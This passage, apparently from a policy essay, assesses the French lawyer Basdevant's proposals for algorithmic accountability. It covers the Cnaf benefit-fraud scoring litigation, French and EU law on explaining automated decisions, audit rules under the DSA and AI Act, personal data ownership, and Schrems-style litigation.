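That disagreement is now before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) oversees the local offices, known as CAF, that pay family, housing and income benefits to 13.8 million households. It scores claimants to choose whose files to check. In January 2026 it introduced a new version of the scoring and, for the first time, published the source code. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model is designed to identify households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months.

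The method is logistic regression, an old technique that is fairly easy to interpret because each characteristic has a fixed weight. Statisticians often express this weight as an odds ratio. If a household has a 10% risk, its odds are 1 to 9. A characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which raises the risk to about 18%. Any ratio above 1 moves a household up the list.

The published version combines two models, with 17 and 11 variables, while Cnaf moves to pre-filled income declarations. The variables include income relative to the minimum wage, whether the claimant and any partner work, and how often the household has moved on and off the RSA, France's minimum income benefit. Cnaf left out nationality, gender, address, earlier checks and how often people log in to their accounts. It kept economic circumstances, which it calls unavoidable.

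Leaving out a characteristic does not always remove its influence. In *Mémoire en observations*, a brief for the organisations challenging the system, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026) relies on an internal Cnaf study that compared claimants with the top 5% of scores to all claimants. Under both the old and new versions, the top 5% included a disproportionate share of people on the RSA, housing benefit, the allowance for disabled children, and a benefit that goes mainly to single parents, most of whom are women.

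As quoted in the brief, Cnaf disputes that its own study is reliable or significant. It accepts that the targeting tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households, though less on those with no income at all, and argues that choosing files at random would simply shift the checks to other people. Some over-representation is expected because people whose benefits depend on their income have more to declare and more chances to make a mistake, but that does not settle whether the extra scrutiny is fair. It would help to know how many errors the scoring finds compared with random checks, and the two sides disagree about how effective the scoring is. The model looks only for overpayments, although Cnaf says the checks can also turn up money owed to claimants.

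The parties also disagree about how much the score matters. Cnaf says it accounts for less than 1% of all checks and that a human inspector always decides. But most of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of records. Of the 2.5 million that inspectors carried out on documents or in person, the score prompted 6.5%, or about 162,000. According to minutes quoted by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, inspectors see the files in descending order of score and check almost all of the top 1%, so the human decision seems to make little difference for those households.

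Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. The Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the coalition's statement, welcomes the publication of the code but says that "transparency alone is not enough". France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, has also sent observations to the court, which the coalition says confirm serious discrimination. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling has been found. The code Cnaf published in January was only the new version, so a household checked in 2024 could not use it to find out why. In February the applicants were still asking for the version in use when they sued.

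### Human black boxes

Basdevant answered the objection that humans are black boxes too by saying that people can recognise the motives behind a human decision and contest them. Research on hiring suggests that recognising them is harder than he allows. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan describe answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a disparity that no applicant could have discovered from their own rejection.

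Anyone with access to a scoring program, such as the Cnaf code, can run that kind of test far more easily by changing one input and recalculating the score. Basdevant's reply therefore works for secret algorithms but is much weaker for published ones. He could add that scale matters, because a bad formula harms everyone it scores, not just the people who come to one prejudiced clerk's desk. But correcting the formula once also corrects it for everyone.

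Human suspicion also triggers benefit checks in France. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights association and one of the applicants in the scoring case, says that the police request several thousand CAF checks a year and do not have to justify them. It has documented checks on "yellow vest" protesters after they were arrested at a demonstration. These are an opponent's claims, but if they are accurate, people checked this way have even less to contest than those with a high score, because there is no list of criteria to examine. In November 2026 the association went to court over the rules that let the police and benefit offices exchange information.

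## The legal safeguards the authors call for, and what the law now provides

Basdevant and Mignard start with access to information, because people can hardly contest a score if they don't know what went into it. In *Big Data et intelligence artificielle* they discuss public and private algorithms separately, because French law in 2018 gave a student refused a university place better access to the rules behind the decision than a customer refused a loan.

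### Public algorithms

Their public example is Admission Post-Bac (APB), the old university placement platform. When a non-selective course had too many applicants, APB sorted them by where they lived and how they had ranked their choices, then drew lots among those still tied. In 2016 a pupils' association, Droits des lycéens, asked for the source code. The education ministry eventually sent part of it, about twenty printed pages.

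Parliament adopted the Digital Republic law that October. According to *France* (2026), a survey of French law on public algorithms, the law classes algorithms as administrative documents, which people can ask to see. Under Article L. 311-3-1 of the code governing relations between the public and the administration, an authority that used an algorithm to make an individual decision must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also explain the algorithm's rules and how it applied them. Under the French government's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a month's silence counts as a refusal, so an authority cannot block a challenge by ignoring the request. The decree also entitles people to the data used and the weights applied in their own case. An APB candidate, for instance, might have learned that she had drawn number 212 for 180 places.

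The article covers decisions that an official takes with an algorithm's help as well as fully automated ones, as the government noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018). The amendment made fully automated decisions void if they lacked the notice. That penalty took effect in July 2020, but it does not apply to decisions in which a human also took part. There are also exceptions, including for information that would hamper the detection of offences, which matters for fraud scoring. In a written question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the government how the family benefits agency was applying the duty. The agency published its scoring code only in 2026.

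In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which checks that French laws comply with the constitution, ruled on self-learning programs, the kind that most worried Basdevant and Mignard. It held that an authority must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Basdevant and Mignard do not mention this ruling in their September article, although it supports their argument. The ruling leaves a fairly large gap, because an authority can use a self-learning system as long as an official takes the final decision, and the official may simply follow the recommendation.

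The Council's second important ruling concerned Parcoursup, which replaced APB in 2018. University committees rank the applicants on Parcoursup, and some use formulas for a first sort. Parliament had exempted these local formulas from the ordinary disclosure rules to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, and the student union UNEF challenged the exemption. In April 2020 the Council upheld it, on condition that each institution publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used algorithms. A rejected candidate can also ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. This is much less information than the 2017 decree provides for, since the decree includes the weights. Because the general criteria are published after the round, they are more useful to the following year's applicants.

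### Private algorithms and trade secrets

For private algorithms, Basdevant and Mignard turn to article 22 of the GDPR, which also binds public bodies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

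Basdevant and Mignard argue that people's right to know the logic of a private algorithm is largely theoretical, because recital 63 of the GDPR denies them the information whenever trade secrets or intellectual property protect it. They misread the recital, under which access should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". Recitals also only guide interpretation, and the right itself is in article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

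French law had gone a little further by the time Basdevant and Mignard wrote. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed requiring anyone who made automated decisions on the basis of a contract or consent to disclose the rules on request, except for secrets protected by law. That wording is now in article 47 of France's data protection act. It gave bank customers something close to the right that APB candidates had, but companies could still claim that the most important rules were secret.

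Basdevant and Mignard correctly predicted that companies would claim this, though they read the recital less accurately. After a lender turned down an applicant, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her the score and an outline of the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions, not the bureau. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau would not have to give an explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The Court also read article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

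In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with €200 more in monthly income. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right of access. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

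These rulings largely resolve the complaint about recital 63, at least for people who know they were rejected by an automated system and are willing to challenge the decision, even over a €10 phone contract.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states backed off, and in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) EDRi welcomed an early compromise that dropped the restructuring. The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps the right but clarifies the contract exception in companies' favour. A company could rely on the exception even if a human could have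 taken the same decision, so a bank with plenty of loan officers could more easily automate lending.

The same draft would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they can show that it is abusive, for example because the person offers to withdraw it in exchange for a benefit. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, dated 21 October 2026, reports that governments agreed their final position that day. Parliament has not yet settled its own, so the existing article 22 still applies.

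### Independent audit

An explanation of one case rarely reveals a pattern. The Austrian customer could learn that a higher income would have got her the phone contract without learning whether the program treated women worse than men. Finding that out requires many cases and access to the system, which is the best argument for the audits Basdevant and Mignard suggest. They cautiously ask whether there should be ways to audit algorithms, for example through a college of independent experts. They also say that companies should not always be able to use business secrecy to block such checks.

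The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 now requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the act, which include assessing the risks its recommendation systems create. These auditors are less independent than a public college of experts would be, because the company chooses and pays them. The act has rules against conflicts of interest, but auditors who want to be hired again still have a reason to be lenient. The audit requirement also does not cover banks and insurers.

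The AI Act of 2024 covers them, since its list of high-risk uses includes credit assessment, education and employment. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For most uses on the list, including credit scoring, developers assess their own compliance and don't need an outside auditor's approval before the system goes on sale. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision, even if a human made it. That right would apply to some of the cases article 22 misses.

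Most of this is still to come. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the omnibus that legislators have already adopted, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the date for uses such as credit and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

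The same regulation provides for something close to the college of experts. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the AI Act, can now appoint independent experts and auditors, inspect a company's premises and order it to explain its systems. But it mainly supervises AI inside the largest platforms, and systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities remain responsible for supervising an ordinary bank's credit score.

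Another change could make audits more useful. To check whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group or disabled people, an auditor usually needs to know who belongs to the group, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI, and mentions tools that score applicants for public permits or licences.

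### Owning personal data

Some French liberals wanted to give people power over their personal data through a property right instead. In January 2018 GenerationLibre, a think tank founded by the philosopher Gaspard Koenig, argued for this right in *Mes data sont à moi* ("My data are mine"). Under this proposal, people could sell their data, or keep them and pay for online services.

Basdevant opposes ownership of personal data. Besides the practical objections about pricing and exclusivity, he argues that French law gives people rights over their data because of who they are, and that those rights protect more than an economic value. Treating data as an extension of the person that someone could own, like a kidney or a lung, risks turning parts of our personality into merchandise. He adds that property law differs from country to country, which would make ownership hard to enforce.

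GenerationLibre answered the objection about price by proposing that intermediaries negotiate for individuals and collect the small payments, much as collecting societies do for songwriters. Its supporters also reply that data are already merchandise, and that only the person who supplies them goes unpaid. That reply has some force. Basdevant's joke about owning the name "Adrien" is also aimed at a cruder form of ownership than anyone needs to defend, since French celebrities can charge for the commercial use of their image without stopping other people from looking like them.

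Even so, Basdevant is probably right about the outcome. Facebook's revenue per European user was less than $40 in 2018, so even a generous share would have been small. Data also often concern several people. Someone who sells her genetic data, for example, reveals a good deal about her brother. Ownership would do least for the borrowers he and Mignard worry about, because a lender could require them to transfer their data to get a loan. A borrower would then have given up data that could count against her and would still not know how the lender used it.

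The law is still consistent with his view. The Digital Republic law gave people the right to decide and control how their personal data is used, but did not make them its owners. Under the GDPR they can withdraw consent at any time, which is hard to reconcile with a sale. In November 2023 Meta gave Europeans a choice similar to GenerationLibre's, between paying for Facebook and Instagram and accepting personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under EU competition rules for large platforms, because it had not offered a free version that used less personal data.

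### Schrems and organised opposition

Few people will sue over their own data, so Basdevant wants organisations that can do it for them. His model is Max Schrems, the Austrian law student whose case brought down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. In the interview, Basdevant says this happened seven years after Safe Harbor began, but it was fifteen. The Commission approved the arrangement in July 2000, and the Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015. Schrems's formal opponent in the case was the Irish data protection authority, which had refused to investigate his complaint about Facebook.

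The correct figure makes the example stronger but also more worrying. One student defeated an arrangement that thousands of companies relied on, but only after it had stood for about fifteen years. The Court struck down its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, after another case involving Schrems, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. Litigation can force governments to renegotiate, but it has not settled the conflict between European data protection law and American surveillance law.

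Schrems later founded noyb, short for "none of your business". Basdevant wants more groups like it, modelled on the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States. Article 80 of the GDPR helps such groups by allowing people to authorise a non-profit organisation to bring complaints and court cases on their behalf.

These groups now have to defend the law as well as enforce it. noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks the position governments adopted in October, which would let companies rely on a "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI. Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The term fits poorly with a campaign about fundamental rights, because only owners can be expropriated. According to noyb, the new clause would automatically make such processing lawful and add no real safeguards. The Council's more guarded June draft allowed for people's rights to override the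 company's interest and listed safeguards such as an unconditional right to object.

noyb also says that Germany supported the text. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia, though its known objections were largely about cookies. noyb is a campaigning organisation, and its account of a text needs checking like anyone else's. The member states did resist the Commission on another important point, as White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains. They refused to narrow the definition of personal data, a change that could have taken some data out of the GDPR altogether.

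### Judges, coders and citizens

Basdevant calls for judges who know statistics and coders who know ethics, which is mainly a matter of better training. He also wants research institutes where engineers work with sociologists and historians, as they do at Harvard and Stanford.

An example illustrates the case for teaching judges statistics. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 benefit claimants cheat, and a program catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 10% of honest claimants. It will flag 18 cheats and 98 honest people, so about 84% of those it flags have done nothing wrong. A judge who hears only that the program is "90% accurate" may well assume that most of the people it flags have cheated. French judges can appoint an expert and do not need to be able to build a model, but they do need to know to ask how many honest people the program flags. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, judges may also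 have to decide how much of a secret scoring method a customer needs to see.

Ethics training for programmers is a weaker remedy. A developer who notices that a variable disadvantages single mothers still has to persuade an employer who may profit from using it, and the training gives her no power to refuse. It works better alongside audits or legal duties, which give the employer a reason to listen.

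France did roughly what Basdevant wanted on research. In 2019, after the Villani report, the government chose four interdisciplinary AI institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. Their work, however, is more technical than the broad debate on society he had in mind.

The law on education has recently become weaker. The AI Act originally required companies and public bodies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support that understanding, because legislators thought the original duty too heavy, especially for smaller firms. The rule never covered the people affected by a decision. Basdevant pays them more attention in 2020, arguing that citizens need "digital literacy" to regain control over their data.

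### A social contract

Basdevant's 2020 essay contains the idea of a new social contract, although the phrase does not appear there, in the interview or in his joint article with Mignard. He argues that people accept rules because of the way a society decides on them. If people felt that systems of selection settled their lives in advance, he writes, "adherence to democracy would collapse".

Under the contract, people would let institutions collect data about them and score them. In return, the institutions would tell them about it, give reasons, allow a human review and let outsiders check the system. Consent would have to come through elected legislatures, not from clicking "I agree" on a platform's terms. The legislatures would also decide which criteria institutions could not use.

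Existing law does more to set obligations for institutions than to secure people's consent. People have gained rights to an explanation and a review, but they mostly use them after someone else has chosen the criteria. Even when a parliament debated the system, as with Parcoursup, it left the ranking formulas to the universities. noyb makes a similar complaint about the proposed changes to the GDPR, which the Commission fast-tracked without a fundamental-rights assessment. Rudl reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating the final text with the governments until then.
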